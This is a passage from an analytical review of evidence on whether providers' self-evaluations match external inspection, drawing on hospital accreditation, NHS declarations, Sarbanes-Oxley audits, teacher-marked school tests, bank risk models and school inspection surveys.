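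*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) examined state pollution-prevention programmes, some of which charged filing fees or penalized plants that failed to file reports. Plants responded to these measures only for chemicals that regulators can easily monitor. An earlier paper on the same programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, pointed out that better monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can check the reports' accuracy. A fall in reported pollution is therefore most convincing for chemicals that someone outside the plant can measure.

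State laws also differed in how much protection they gave to firms that audited themselves. Guerrero and Innes compared industries in different states from 1989 to 2003. Legal privilege for audit documents and limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution, and government enforcement activity also fell. Sweeping immunity led to more pollution and more inspections. This fits David Dana's objection that immunity weakens firms' reasons to prevent violations.

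The 20% fall in accidental releases is the factory result that bears most directly on the effect self-evaluation adds to inspection. Both groups were subject to inspection under the same statute, the researchers measured how often inspectors came, and the outcome was environmental harm rather than the quality of a firm's documents. However, the companies that showed this effect had volunteered. For a regulator considering whether to make self-evaluation compulsory, Bennear deserves at least as much weight, because the plants in that study had no choice. It is encouraging that both effects are in the same direction, especially given Short and Toffel's finding that commitments made under threat tend to be weaker.

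Self-evaluation may also work more easily in factories than in schools. A manager can measure how much solvent is wasted, and reducing that waste saves the company money, so an honest review can pay for itself. A school that finds that its mathematics teaching is poor gets no such saving, and the remedy is much less obvious.

### A hospital before and after its accreditation visit

Factory studies track changes from year to year, which is too coarse to show what happens in the months around an inspection. In *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, Devkaran and O’Farrell (2015) tracked a 150-bed private hospital in Abu Dhabi month by month from 2009 to 2012. They used 27 measures and a random sample of each month's patient records. Surveyors from Joint Commission International (JCI), an American accreditation body, visited the hospital in December 2009.

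There was no comparison hospital. The study was an interrupted time series, which uses a provider's own earlier trend to predict what would have happened without the event. For each measure Y in month t, the researchers fitted

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂V + β₃A + error

where V is 0 before the visit and 1 after it, and A counts the months since the visit. β₁ is the monthly trend before the visit, β₂ is any sudden jump or drop at the visit, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

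In the year before the visit, 20 of the 27 measures had a rising trend, and 13 of these trends were statistically significant, although the abstract describes all 20 as significant. Immediately after the visit, seven measures got significantly worse and two got better. The trend worsened significantly for 13 measures and improved for one. Devkaran and O'Farrell concluded that the hospital had worked hard to prepare and then found the improvement difficult to sustain. For the anaesthesia measures, they suggested that staff had no incentive to sustain it with the next visit three years away.

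A significant drop followed by a significantly worse trend can describe a hospital that reached the maximum and stayed there, and the coefficients support this more favourable interpretation. For example, staff completed about 55% of consent forms for anaesthesia and sedation at the start of 2009, and the fitted line rises by 5.0 points a month, reaching an impossible 115% after 12 months. The model then estimates a drop of 15.4 points, which returns the line to 100%, and a change in trend of −4.95 points a month, which leaves the new trend close to zero.

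The same thing happened with the other measures that supposedly fell. Six of the seven are percentages, and the line for each passes 100% by the time of the visit. The seventh is the MRSA infection rate, and its line falls below zero. Straight lines describe these measures poorly because the measures are approaching a limit.

Some of the decline was probably real, because the hospital's average compliance also dipped just after the visit. It then settled at around 90%, about 20 points above its level at the start of 2009, and stayed near there until the data end in December 2012. The next visit was due at about that time, so preparations for it may have helped keep compliance high at the end, but they can't explain why it stayed high in 2010 and 2011.

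The gains therefore lasted between visits, which counts against the prediction that paperwork surges before an inspection and then lapses. But the gains were very largely in paperwork. Nearly all of the 17 measures behind the 90% average record whether staff completed a form, an assessment or a check. The measures include pain assessments, consent forms, anaesthesia care plans and typed reports after operations.

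Some of this documentation concerns important safety checks. At the start of 2009, staff complied only about a quarter of the time with the "time-out", a pause before surgery to confirm that they have the right patient and the right operation. The hospital introduced JCI's protocol for safe surgery that July, and JCI fails any hospital that does not meet this standard. The records would look the same whether surgical teams began to pause and check, which would have made patients safer, or only began to tick the box.

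The measures closer to patients' health changed much less. Accreditation had no significant effect on deaths, surgical infections or unplanned returns to the operating theatre within 48 hours. Devkaran and O'Farrell attribute this to the standards, which mostly concern structure and process and do not address individual doctors' clinical decisions. Deaths and unplanned returns to theatre are also rare, so data from one hospital could easily fail to show a real improvement.

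Reported medication errors fell after the visit, but the hospital had started a project to reduce them three months earlier, and the number of reported errors depends on how willing staff are to report them. Laboratory tests used to diagnose heart attacks became steadily faster after the visit. This improvement is more likely to be real but has less to do with accreditation. Devkaran and O'Farrell attribute it to pressure from the emergency department and a new procedure for treating heart attacks.

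A weakness in the design makes it hard to measure the effect of accreditation. The "before" period was the year the hospital was preparing, and JCI required evidence of four months' compliance before the visit. The 2009 trend is therefore part of the effect of accreditation, and projecting it forward doesn't show how the hospital would have performed without accreditation. Estimating that would have required records from before the preparations began and, ideally, a similar hospital that was not seeking accreditation.

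The study also did not vary self-evaluation. Devkaran and O'Farrell recommended frequent self-evaluation and unannounced visits to keep standards up. JCI required neither between its visits, although its American parent body made hospitals judge their own compliance every year. The hospital kept its gains without these requirements, but throughout the three years it audited a sample of its own records every month and corrected errors in the data, which is a fairly serious form of self-evaluation. That may be why the forms were still complete in 2012, long after the surveyors' visit.

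## How well self-ratings match what outside checks find

The hospital in Abu Dhabi audited its own records, so its staff had some reason to trust the figures they were acting on. Many providers have less reason to trust theirs. If a school wrongly rates its mathematics teaching as good and its library as poor, its improvement plan will be about the library, and staff can carry out every later step of the cycle perfectly without improving the mathematics teaching.

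Self-ratings can match outside checks without the service getting any better. In the Madhya Pradesh trial, the ratings predicted test scores and teacher absence, but the schools carried on as before. A poor match still suggests that the self-evaluation cycle is failing at its first step.

### How much a clean declaration is worth

Regulators often collect self-ratings as declarations that a provider meets a standard. How much a declaration should reassure the regulator depends mostly on what share of providers that breach the standard also declare that they meet it.

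Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 providers breach a standard. Of the 900 that comply, 98% declare compliance and the rest judge themselves too harshly. Of the 100 in breach, 80% also declare compliance, because they haven't checked, have misunderstood the standard or are hiding the breach.

| | Compliant providers | Providers in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Declare compliance | 882 | 80 |
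| Declare a breach | 18 | 20 |

The regulator receives 962 clean declarations, of which 80 are wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a provider with a clean declaration is in breach is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 8.3%

The chance that a provider had a breach was 10% before any provider made a declaration, so the regulator has learned very little from the clean declarations. It learns more from the declared breaches, because 20 of the 38 providers that declare a breach have one (53%).

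If only 30% of the providers in breach declare compliance, because inspection is likely and the penalty for a false declaration is severe, then 30 of the 912 clean declarations are wrong. The chance that a provider with a clean declaration is in breach falls to 3.3%, so the threat of inspection makes the declarations much more informative.

Users are no better off yet, because 100 providers are still in breach. Seventy of them now admit it, but somebody still has to fix the faults. The fall from 80% to 30% also assumes that the threat works on providers that don't know about their faults. It will work on them only if it makes them look for faults, which is the problem Pfaff and Sanchirico modelled.

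A regulator can estimate the 8.3%, rather than guess it, by inspecting a random sample of the providers that declared compliance and counting how many are in breach. England's healthcare regulator did something close to this.

### The annual health check

From 2005 the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator of healthcare in England, rated every trust in the National Health Service (NHS) through the annual health check. Trusts are the organisations that run NHS hospitals and other services, or pay for them. The last ratings covered 2008–2009. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the system worked. Each trust's board publicly declared whether it complied with each of the government's core standards. The Commission compared the declarations with data it already had, then inspected the trusts that looked most likely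 to have an undeclared breach and some others chosen at random.

Boards were quite willing to admit some faults. In the first year, 43% declared at least one breach, according to the Healthcare Commission's *Annual report 2006/2007* (2007). One in five admitted not managing their records properly, while 7% admitted breaching the standard on safe handling of medicines.

The Commission had reasons to expect some honesty from trusts. Its former staff told the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) that it lowered the scores of trusts that had wrongly declared compliance and was less likely to inspect those that had admitted non-compliance. These incentives are roughly those in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

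To decide which declarations to doubt, analysts turned every piece of data into a score

z = (y − t) / s₀

where y is the trust's figure, t is the expected figure and s₀ is the amount by which y would typically vary by chance if the trust were exactly on standard. For example, if a hospital has 60 infections where 45 would be normal, s₀ is about √45 = 6.7 and z is 2.2, which would be fairly unusual by chance. (The real system also allowed for the fact that trusts usually differ by more than chance alone would explain.)

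Scores on a common scale can be combined. If five unrelated indicators each have a z of 1, none of them is remarkable, but the combined score is 5/√5 = 2.2. If the five are correlated, they partly repeat the same information, so the combined score should be lower, at 1.3 if the correlation between every pair is 0.5. By 2007–2008 the Commission was working with more than 1,700 items of data.

In 2006, inspectors overturned 26% of the declarations they checked at trusts chosen by risk and 13% of those they checked at trusts chosen at random. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that this difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.008). Blunt, Chitnis and Roberts report in *Automated Risk Detection* that targeted inspections found twice as many breaches as random ones in the first year and three times as many in the second. The three researchers worked for the Commission and were describing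 their own system, but the random inspections gave it a fair test.

The 13% from the random visits matters more for judging the accuracy of self-ratings, because the 26% covers only trusts that worried the Commission. The random visits show that false declarations were less common at other trusts, but far from rare.

Targeted inspection finds twice as many errors per visit, but it would miss most errors. Suppose that trusts make 1,000 declarations of compliance, that the high-risk tenth of trusts make 100 of them, and that the error rates of 26% for high-risk trusts and 13% for the others apply throughout. The high-risk trusts then make 26 wrong declarations and the others make 117, so about four-fifths of the errors are at trusts that targeted inspection would not visit.

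That calculation is rough. Inspectors usually examined only about five standards per visit and picked those that looked most doubtful, so the error rate across all the standards may have been lower than 13%. An overturned declaration may still have been honest. Blunt and colleagues note that the standards were broad and loosely defined, so a board and an inspector could disagree in good faith.

Counting trusts instead of declarations gives larger figures. In 2005–2006 the Commission downgraded 55 trusts as a result of its visits. The inquiry reported this as almost 10% of all 570 trusts, but the Commission visited only about a quarter of them, so it downgraded about 40% of those it visited. In 2006–2007 inspectors made 85 visits and overturned at least one declaration at 17 trusts, or 20%. Four of the 17 had been chosen for a visit at random.

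The share of trusts declaring full compliance rose in the second year, according to a press release reproduced in WiredGov's *Healthcare watchdog to cross-check NHS performance* (2007). Greater honesty alone would not explain the rise, because trusts that were more honest about the same faults would have admitted more of them. Trusts may have fixed some faults, or they may have become better at producing the evidence that inspectors wanted. The counts for the two years also may not measure quite the same thing, since a trust can have a declaration overturned without losing its rating.

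### What the inspectors checked

The value of an outside check depends on what inspectors examine. An inspection for the annual health check could consist entirely of reading documents. To check a standard on staff training, inspectors would ask for a training programme and a list of who had attended, but would not ask the nurses whether the training was any good. When inspectors confirmed a declaration, they were often confirming only that the trust had the right paperwork. They visited Mid Staffordshire in mid-2007, when care there was already failing badly, and found no breach.

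The Commission also made errors in the other direction. It judged one trust to be in breach of certain standards because the trust couldn't produce the required documents, although Commission staff had visited the hospital and seen that it had been rebuilt to meet the standard. So the 13% may include some trusts that were doing what they had declared, and it certainly leaves out some whose documents made their care look better than it was.

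A declaration could also be accurate and still mislead. One standard required trusts to have "systems in place" to tell patients how to complain. Only 22 of the 570 trusts declared a breach in 2005–2006. Marcia Fry, a former Commission official, told the inquiry that many trusts knew they were poor at this but took the words literally. A trust with such a system met the standard even if it informed patients poorly, so an inspection of its declaration would find nothing wrong. The same problem arose in Danish palliative care, and better checks can't solve it unless the standard also improves.

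### Company accounts with and without an auditor's check

The annual health check doesn't show what the declarations would have been like without inspection. American company law allows a better comparison, because all public companies must carry out much the same self-evaluation but only some must have it checked by an outsider.

Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, requires managers to judge every year whether their company's internal controls over financial reporting are effective. These controls are the procedures that keep the accounts correct, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment can't also record it. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to give its own opinion on the controls. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that companies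 with less than $75 million of publicly traded stock are exempt from the auditor requirement. About 5,500 companies were below that threshold when Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010.

This compares self-evaluation with inspection (B) to self-evaluation without it (D). Exempt companies fit D only imperfectly, because auditors still check their accounts, though not their judgement of their own controls.

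*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that about 9.3% of the exempt companies that declared their controls effective actually had ineffective ones, compared with 5.8% with an auditor's check, according to a summary by freewritings.law (2018). The check therefore removed a little over a third of the wrong declarations. These numbers are close to the invented ones in the example above. They are estimates because no database identifies the companies that are wrong about their controls.

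An auditor can correct a company's rating by finding faults that managers missed or by disagreeing about how serious a known fault is. Bedard and Graham found evidence of both in audit firms' records, reported in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011). Auditors had found about three-quarters of the faults that companies had not yet fixed, usually by testing the controls. Companies also tended to rate faults as less severe than their auditors did. The three-quarters figure probably understates managers' ability to find faults, because it leaves out any that they found and fixed themselves.

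Ge and colleagues also tried to estimate what the errors cost. Exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but those that wrongly declared their controls effective lost an estimated $719 million in operating performance because they didn't fix the faults. The total value of their shares also fell by $935 million later than it would have if investors had known about the faults. This last figure is not a loss in the same sense, since a shareholder who sells at too high a price gains what the buyer loses.

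The $719 million estimate is one of the few attempts to measure what a wrong self-rating costs, and it supports the idea that a provider that thinks it is doing well won't fix its faults. But it holds only if the unrepaired faults caused the poor performance. Managers who misjudge their accounting controls may well misjudge other things, and if those mistakes also hurt performance, a correct rating would have recovered less of the money.

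GAO found that from 2005 to 2011, exempt companies were generally more likely than others to restate their accounts (correct figures they had already published). This is weaker evidence for the auditor's check, because exempt companies are smaller and might make more mistakes under any rules.

One study, *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative*, points the other way. It compared small companies exempt from an auditor's check of their internal controls with slightly larger companies subject to that check. After the law required the exempt companies to judge their own controls, their risk of serious errors in the accounts fell significantly more than the larger companies' risk did. Outsiders were already auditing the accounts, so this is fairly close to the effect of adding self-evaluation to inspection, measured by an outcome other than the self-rating.

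This result calls for caution because the larger companies had started earlier and may already have made their easy improvements, while the exempt ones may have had more errors to correct. But it is compatible with the result of Ge and colleagues. Perhaps the duty to examine their controls led many managers to fix them, while roughly one in eleven of the exempt companies that declared their controls effective was wrong. If so, a regulator could reasonably require self-evaluation without trusting every rating it produces.

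Auditors miss faults too. Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud* describes a study of 14,000 auditors' opinions on controls at large and midsized companies. In about 70% of cases where a fraud came to light, the auditor had not reported a serious weakness in the preceding three years. Comparing managers' ratings with auditors' opinions will therefore not reveal faults that neither of them noticed.

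In May 2026 the American securities regulator, the SEC, proposed to exempt every company below a new threshold of $2 billion from the check, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors and so has an interest in the matter, cites an SEC estimate that this would exempt about 60% of the companies now subject to the check. Managers would still have to judge their own controls, according to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*. The figures of 9.3% and 5.8% can't simply be applied to these companies, which are larger than those Ge and colleagues studied and probably have more accounting staff. Still, the proposal would move a large group of companies from B towards D.

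### Teachers who mark their own pupils' tests

The largest gap between a self-rating and an outside check comes from Madhya Pradesh, the Indian state where the trial of improvement plans took place. Since 2011, the state has tested all pupils in its government primary and middle schools every year, six to seven million children in about 110,000 schools. Teachers supervise and mark the tests in their own schools, so the results are in effect each school's report on itself. Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, checked these results by retesting pupils on some of the same multiple-choice questions.

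The official test took place in January 2017. About a month later, the researchers' own staff visited 283 schools without warning and supervised a second test, which the research team marked centrally. The researchers could then compare each pupil's answers to the same question on the two tests.

| Subject | Correct answers, official test | Correct answers, independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.0% | 25.1% |
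| Hindi | 71.7% | 37.9% |

Overall, the official results showed about twice the achievement that the independent test did. (If the mathematics questions had four options each, pupils would have scored 25% by guessing.)

Cheating may not explain the whole gap, because pupils may have forgotten what they prepared for the official test a month earlier, or not tried very hard for strangers. To examine this, Singh and Berg compared grade 7 with grade 8, where the state had introduced several versions of the question paper and sent the answers to another school for marking. In mathematics the gap was about 54 percentage points in grade 7 and about 27 in grade 8. In Hindi it was about 36 points in grade 7 and about 9 in grade 8. Forgetting and lack of effort should affect both grades about equally, so the smaller gaps in grade 8 are good evidence of cheating in grade 7. The gap that remained in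 grade 8 could be due to cheating that the new measures didn't prevent, or to forgetting or lack of effort.

The researchers also watched the official test in 51 classrooms at other schools. Even with an observer present, pupils copied in 50 of the classrooms, and in 20 the teacher left the room for part of the test. Teachers also commonly gave hints or helped pupils correct a wrong answer.

The inflation was worst for the weakest pupils, for whom accurate information would have been most useful. In Hindi, the official test overstated the results of the weakest tenth of pupils by just over 40 points and the strongest tenth by less than 15. The state meant the test to identify pupils and schools that needed extra help, but the share of schools with failing grades fell from 21% in 2012–2013 to 3% in 2016–2017, while independent surveys showed no comparable improvement.

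Individual answers contained very little information. In the grades without the extra precautions, pupils who had officially answered a mathematics question correctly were only 4.3 percentage points more likely to answer it correctly in the independent test than pupils who had officially got it wrong. In grade 8 the difference was about 9 points larger. As in the Bayes example, a report of success is weak evidence when nearly everybody reports success.

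The official results still ranked schools fairly well, since schools that did better than others in the official test usually also did better in the independent one. This qualifies the earlier trial's finding that ratings in Madhya Pradesh predicted which schools would have better test scores, because ratings can do that even if every school's rating is far too high. A ranking may be enough for choosing which schools to visit first, but it is useless for deciding whether pupils can do division.

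Singh and Berg doubt that the ranking would stay reliable if the state began to use it. Teachers inflated the grades, which officials paid attention to. If money or inspections depended on a school's position in a league table, teachers would have a reason to distort that too.

No pay, promotion or funding formally depended on these tests. Yet a teacher told the researchers that if a school honestly reported low achievement, someone from the administration would demand an explanation, whereas an inflated report brought praise for local officials. Removing formal penalties therefore does not guarantee an honest self-rating. The modest precautions in grade 8 made a large difference without removing the test from the schools' control entirely.

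### Banks that estimate their own risk

Researchers can compare banks' self-ratings with whether borrowers defaulted over the next few years. International rules known as Basel II allow large banks to use their own statistical models, once supervisors have approved them, to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. A bank gains from a low estimate because safer-looking loans let it fund more of its lending with borrowed money and less with its shareholders' capital.

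*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses German records of individual loans to compare banks' own risk estimates with actual defaults. Banks systematically underreported their risk, and those that stood to gain more underreported it more. In an earlier version of the paper, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. At that rate, a bank that expected 200 defaults among 10,000 loans would have 250 to 300.

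German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so some loans were still subject to the older, simpler rules. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the older rules, although the banks had assigned them lower risk. The new rules took effect shortly before the financial crisis, and a crisis can make any honest forecast look too optimistic, but a general recession doesn't easily explain the difference between the two groups.

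In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos compared the risk estimates that American banks reported for large loans they shared. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, reported lower risk for the same loan. The comparison doesn't show which bank was right, but it does show that the estimates depended partly on the bank's own situation, which should not affect them.

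Supervisors had approved models that produced these results, so outside approval of a self-evaluation method does not guarantee accurate results. A model contains thousands of choices that look reasonable, and it is hard for a supervisor to prove that a bank made any one of them to get a lower number.

The German loans also help show whether the provider was mistaken or knew better, which most comparisons of self-ratings leave open. Banks told the regulator that the loans made under their own models were safer, yet charged higher interest on them. The interest rate serves as the kind of confidential rating that nobody asked for in the Danish hospital. It suggests that the banks had a more accurate view of their risk than the one they reported, and used it when their own money was at stake.

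## What school leaders and doctors report in surveys

Researchers who want to know what school or clinic staff did about a self-evaluation usually ask them, because schools and clinics have no equivalent of the interest rates that showed what German banks believed about their own loans. A survey can reach thousands of providers and cover the steps between an inspection and its results, which test scores and medical records don't show. But most of these surveys question only the head of the school or clinic, who is describing their own work.

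### From inspection to better teaching

The largest set of school surveys comes from a project funded by the European Union, which surveyed principals in 2011, 2012 and 2013. The researchers first read official documents and interviewed officials in England, the Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland, the Czech Republic and the Austrian province of Styria, to find out how inspectorates expected inspection to improve schools. The six accounts were similar enough to merge into one, which Altrichter and Kemethofer (2015) summarise in *Does accountability pressure through school inspections promote school improvement?*

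According to this account, inspection influences a school in three ways. Staff learn from the standards what inspectors expect of a good school, they learn from the report where their own school falls short, and parents and others with a stake in the school press for change. The school then evaluates itself more thoroughly and builds its capacity to improve, for example by getting teachers to cooperate and take part in decisions. As a result, teaching improves and pupils learn more. Self-evaluation is therefore an intermediate step, prompted by inspection.

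Gustafsson, Ehren and colleagues (2015) tested this chain in *From inspection to quality* with the answers of principals in the six countries. They used a path model, which estimates the strength of each link between variables and multiplies the strengths along a route. For example, imagine that principals who are one standard deviation above average in how strongly they feel the inspectorate's expectations are 0.4 above average in self-evaluation, and that one standard deviation more self-evaluation goes with 0.5 more capacity building. The indirect link from expectations to capacity building is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. (These coefficients are made up to show the method.)

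Principals who felt clear expectations from the inspectorate reported more self-evaluation and more capacity building. Stakeholders' interest in inspection reports also mattered, but accepting the inspectors' feedback did not have the effect the inspectorates had assumed. Clear expectations were also associated with a narrower range of teaching strategies and less experimentation.

These results fit the inspectorates' account, but they would also fit quite different ones. The three correlations in the example (0.4, 0.5 and 0.2) would be the same if capacity led to self-evaluation and self-evaluation led to expectations. That order is plausible because a school with capable, cooperative staff may evaluate itself more, and a principal who has just worked through the inspectorate's standards will naturally say that they are influential. A larger model can rule out some alternatives, but surveying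 principals only once rarely shows which came first.

The other problem is that the same principal reports both the cause and the effect. Some people view their school favourably or tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. If this tendency accounts for 30% of the variation in each answer, two questions about unrelated things will have a correlation of 0.3, which would look like a respectable link in a path model.

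The survey measured self-evaluation by asking principals how the time they spent on it had changed, from "much less" to "much more". A school that spent weeks polishing its self-evaluation for the inspectors would score highly, even if nobody learned anything from it. So the survey can show that inspection is associated with self-evaluation activity, but it can't distinguish careful self-evaluation from ritualism.

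### Pressure to do well

Altrichter and Kemethofer studied the effects of pressure using the project's data from about 2,300 principals, including some in Switzerland. They compared principals who agreed that they felt pressure to do well on the inspection standards with those who disagreed. All answers are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What principals reported | Low pressure | High pressure | Difference in standard deviations |
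|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on improving self-evaluation | 3.29 | 3.62 | 0.44 |
| Inspection sets expectations | 3.12 | 3.74 | 0.92 |
| Acceptance of feedback | 3.91 | 3.83 | −0.12, possibly chance |
| Discouraging new teaching methods | 1.86 | 2.30 | 0.45 |
| Narrower curriculum and teaching | 1.67 | 2.90 | 1.07 |

Principals under pressure reported more work on self-evaluation than other principals did, as the economic models in an earlier section predict. But the difference in narrowing was more than twice as large. Inspectorates usually write the questions that schools answer in their self-evaluations, so a school that takes self-evaluation seriously may also concentrate on whatever those questions cover.

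Altrichter and Kemethofer warn that principals who feel pressure to improve may also feel pressure to say they are improving. This could explain some of the extra self-evaluation they report, but it explains the narrowing poorly, because principals gain nothing by admitting to it. Resentment might explain the narrowing, because principals who dislike inspection may complain about both the pressure and its effects.

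The differences between countries follow much the same pattern. Average scores for time spent on self-evaluation were 4.03 in England, where principals felt the most pressure, 3.51 in Sweden and 3.19 in Austria. In Sweden and Austria, principals who accepted the inspectors' feedback reported more work on self-evaluation, but there was no such link in England. English principals apparently did a lot of self-evaluation whether or not they found the inspectors' comments useful, as one would expect if they did it mainly because inspectors wanted to see it.

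In all three countries, schools that worked more on self-evaluation also worked more on capacity building. Capacity building is the step that is supposed to turn self-evaluation into improvement, but Altrichter and Kemethofer call the link between the two activities "plausible but trivial". Principals who report a lot of one kind of activity tend to report a lot of the other.

Ehren, Gustafsson and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing effects and side effects of different school inspection systems across Europe*, used survey answers from 2,239 principals to examine which kind of inspection produces the most improvement. They concluded that the most effective inspectorates make extra visits to weak schools on top of the regular ones, judge results as well as teaching, and publish a report on each school. These inspectorates seemed to have their effect partly by improving schools' self-evaluation.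 Extra visits to weak schools were also associated with a narrower curriculum and less experimentation.

The sample of 2,239 covers only six inspection systems, and by Altrichter and Kemethofer's classification, only England and the Netherlands had all three features. Anything else that set those two countries apart could therefore be mistaken for an effect of their inspectorates. England, for example, also published league tables of examination results. "Most effective" here means that principals reported the most improvement, not that pupils learned the most.

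### Paperwork and candour

The project also asked principals about side effects, and Jones, Tymms and colleagues report the answers in *The unintended consequences of school inspection*. Overall, 15% agreed that inspection had narrowed the curriculum and teaching in their school, with 51% agreeing in the Netherlands, 40% in England and 2% in Austria. Some of this narrowing may have been sensible, since a school whose pupils can't read might be right to spend less time on other subjects. The Dutch researchers had deliberately sampled many schools at risk of a bad judgement, where the pressure was probably higher than usual.

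Paperwork was much more common. Across the seven countries, 58% of principals agreed that preparing for inspection mainly meant writing down the school's existing procedures and gathering documents and data. This is some of the best survey evidence that schools produce documents for the inspector, though the question covered preparation in general, not only self-evaluation. Writing down a procedure can also be useful, for instance to a new teacher.

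More pressure did not mean more paperwork. The figures for paperwork were highest in the Czech Republic (84%) and Sweden (79%), where pressure was moderate, while England had 46%. Jones and colleagues suggest that the Czech figure was high because the inspectorate's main aim was to check that schools followed the rules. If so, a regulator that wanted to reduce paperwork would have to change what inspectors ask to see, since making inspection less threatening may not reduce it much.

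Seven percent of principals admitted that the latest information they had sent to the inspectorate made their school look better than it was. The true figure is probably higher, because some principals who had done this would not say so and others would not realise they had.

To check whether principals were being honest, Jones and colleagues also asked teachers in England and the Netherlands whether their principal discouraged new teaching methods that didn't suit the inspectorate. In 80% of cases, the teacher's answer was within one point of the principal's on the five-point scale. This is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because most principals chose low numbers, so many answers would be close by chance. The average and spread for English principals closely match a distribution in which 27% answer 1, 41% answer 2, 23% answer 3, 8% answer 4 and 1% answer 5. If teachers' answers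 had the same distribution, a teacher and a principal answering independently would be within one point of each other about 75% of the time.

Few principals replied in some countries. In Ireland, only 4% of the primary schools and 6% of the secondary schools approached took part in the first year. In England, the schools that replied were similar to those that didn't in their examination results, inspection grades and several other respects. Principals who answer a long questionnaire about inspection may still have stronger opinions about it than those who don't.

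### Following the same schools

In *Mechanisms of Change in Dutch Inspected Schools*, Ehren and Shackleton (2016) repeatedly surveyed principals and teachers in the same Dutch schools, which can help to establish the order in which changes happened. They found that inspection had only a limited effect on teaching conditions. Schools that inspectors had judged weak or very weak increased their work on self-evaluation and capacity building, but they also had the most reason to show inspectors that they were doing something.

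Ehren and Shackleton found that inspection affected principals more than teachers, so surveys that question only principals may report changes that have not reached the classroom. They also found no correlation between improvement work and any of the three influences that the inspectorates expect to cause it (expectations, feedback and stakeholders). They concluded that inspection works through "diffuse and cyclical processes of change". A simpler interpretation is that the inspectorates' account is wrong, at least for Dutch schools.

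In a second test, the project's researchers compared each principal's answers before and after inspection at 658 schools in Sweden and 93 in Austria, so that a principal who always rates the school favourably would not distort the result. After inspection, Swedish principals reported a moderate increase in their school's capacity to improve and slightly better conditions for teaching. Reported work on self-evaluation also rose slightly in both countries, but these increases could be due to chance.

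Of the steps in the chain, self-evaluation therefore has the weakest support in the data best suited to testing it. The timing of the surveys may partly explain this. The "before" survey was done in the autumn of the school year in which the inspectors came, when some schools would already have been preparing. If a school does most of its self-evaluation in the weeks before a visit, a survey during those weeks and another a year later could show no change, or even a fall.

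Styria's inspectors could not impose sanctions or label schools as failing, and the German states that introduced inspection also took a mild approach. In Berlin and Brandenburg, researchers compared inspected schools with a control group over one year and found no effect on school quality as principals and teachers reported it. In Hamburg, however, pupils' reading improved by nearly 0.2 standard deviations after inspection, with a smaller and less consistent gain in mathematics. These comparisons don't show whether self-evaluation contributed to the improvement.

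### Self-evaluation and pupils' results

Schools tend to have more faith in self-evaluation than in inspection. In a European pilot project in the 1990s, more than half of the schools expected self-evaluation to improve teaching significantly, while about a third expected external evaluation to do so. Because these are expectations, judging whether teaching improved also requires evidence of what pupils learn.

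Researchers in the Netherlands asked primary school principals how their schools evaluated themselves and received 939 replies. For 81 of these schools, they also had the inspectorate's judgements and the mathematics results of 2,099 pupils. Some schools focused their self-evaluation on teachers' expertise, some focused on pupils' progress, and some had developed it mainly because of outside pressure. Some approaches were associated with better mathematics results.

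This design avoids the worst problem of the European surveys, because principals didn't mark the mathematics tests. But a good principal may produce both careful self-evaluation and good mathematics teaching. With only 81 schools, a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a modest benefit. When researchers compare several approaches, one may also appear to work by chance.

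All of these schools were subject to inspection, so in one respect the comparison comes close to measuring what self-evaluation adds to inspection. But it compares better and worse ways of self-evaluating, so it doesn't show whether requiring self-evaluation improves quality. Even if thorough self-evaluation goes with good results, schools required to do it might complete the paperwork without evaluating themselves thoroughly.

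### Danish doctors before and after accreditation

Danish family doctors answered surveys before and after accreditation became compulsory for them. In early 2015, about a year before the first visits, researchers invited all 3,403 of them to take part, and 1,906 replied. Forty-five per cent had a negative view of the scheme and 23% a positive one. While 83% considered it a tool for external control, only 42% thought it was one for improving quality. Sixty per cent expected it to reduce their enthusiasm for the job.

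These attitudes could affect the results of self-evaluation as well as doctors' mood. Braithwaite's argument about commitment depends on people seeing the exercise as partly their own, but many Danish doctors saw it as somebody else's, even though their professional organisations had helped write the standards.

The later answers were more favourable. Mølgaard, Bro and Mygind (2022), in *What GPs do to meet accreditation standards*, report on 920 of the 1,230 clinics that surveyors visited during the study. They asked about two of the 16 standards, emergency preparedness (such as for cardiac arrest) and prescription renewal. In 48% of clinics, the doctor who answered said that emergency preparedness was better than before the clinic worked on the standard, and 31% said the same about prescription renewal. Almost all the rest reported no change, and one clinic for each standard reported that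 it had got worse.

The later answers are weak evidence that doctors had become more favourable to accreditation, because both the questions and the respondents had changed since 2015. In 2015, only about 21% of doctors expected accreditation to improve the professional quality of their practice. That question was about the practice as a whole, while the later ones were about two standards that the researchers had chosen for their clinical relevance. In 2015 each doctor answered individually, but after accreditation the doctor most involved in the work answered for the clinic. That doctor may have been reluctant to say that months of work had achieved nothing.

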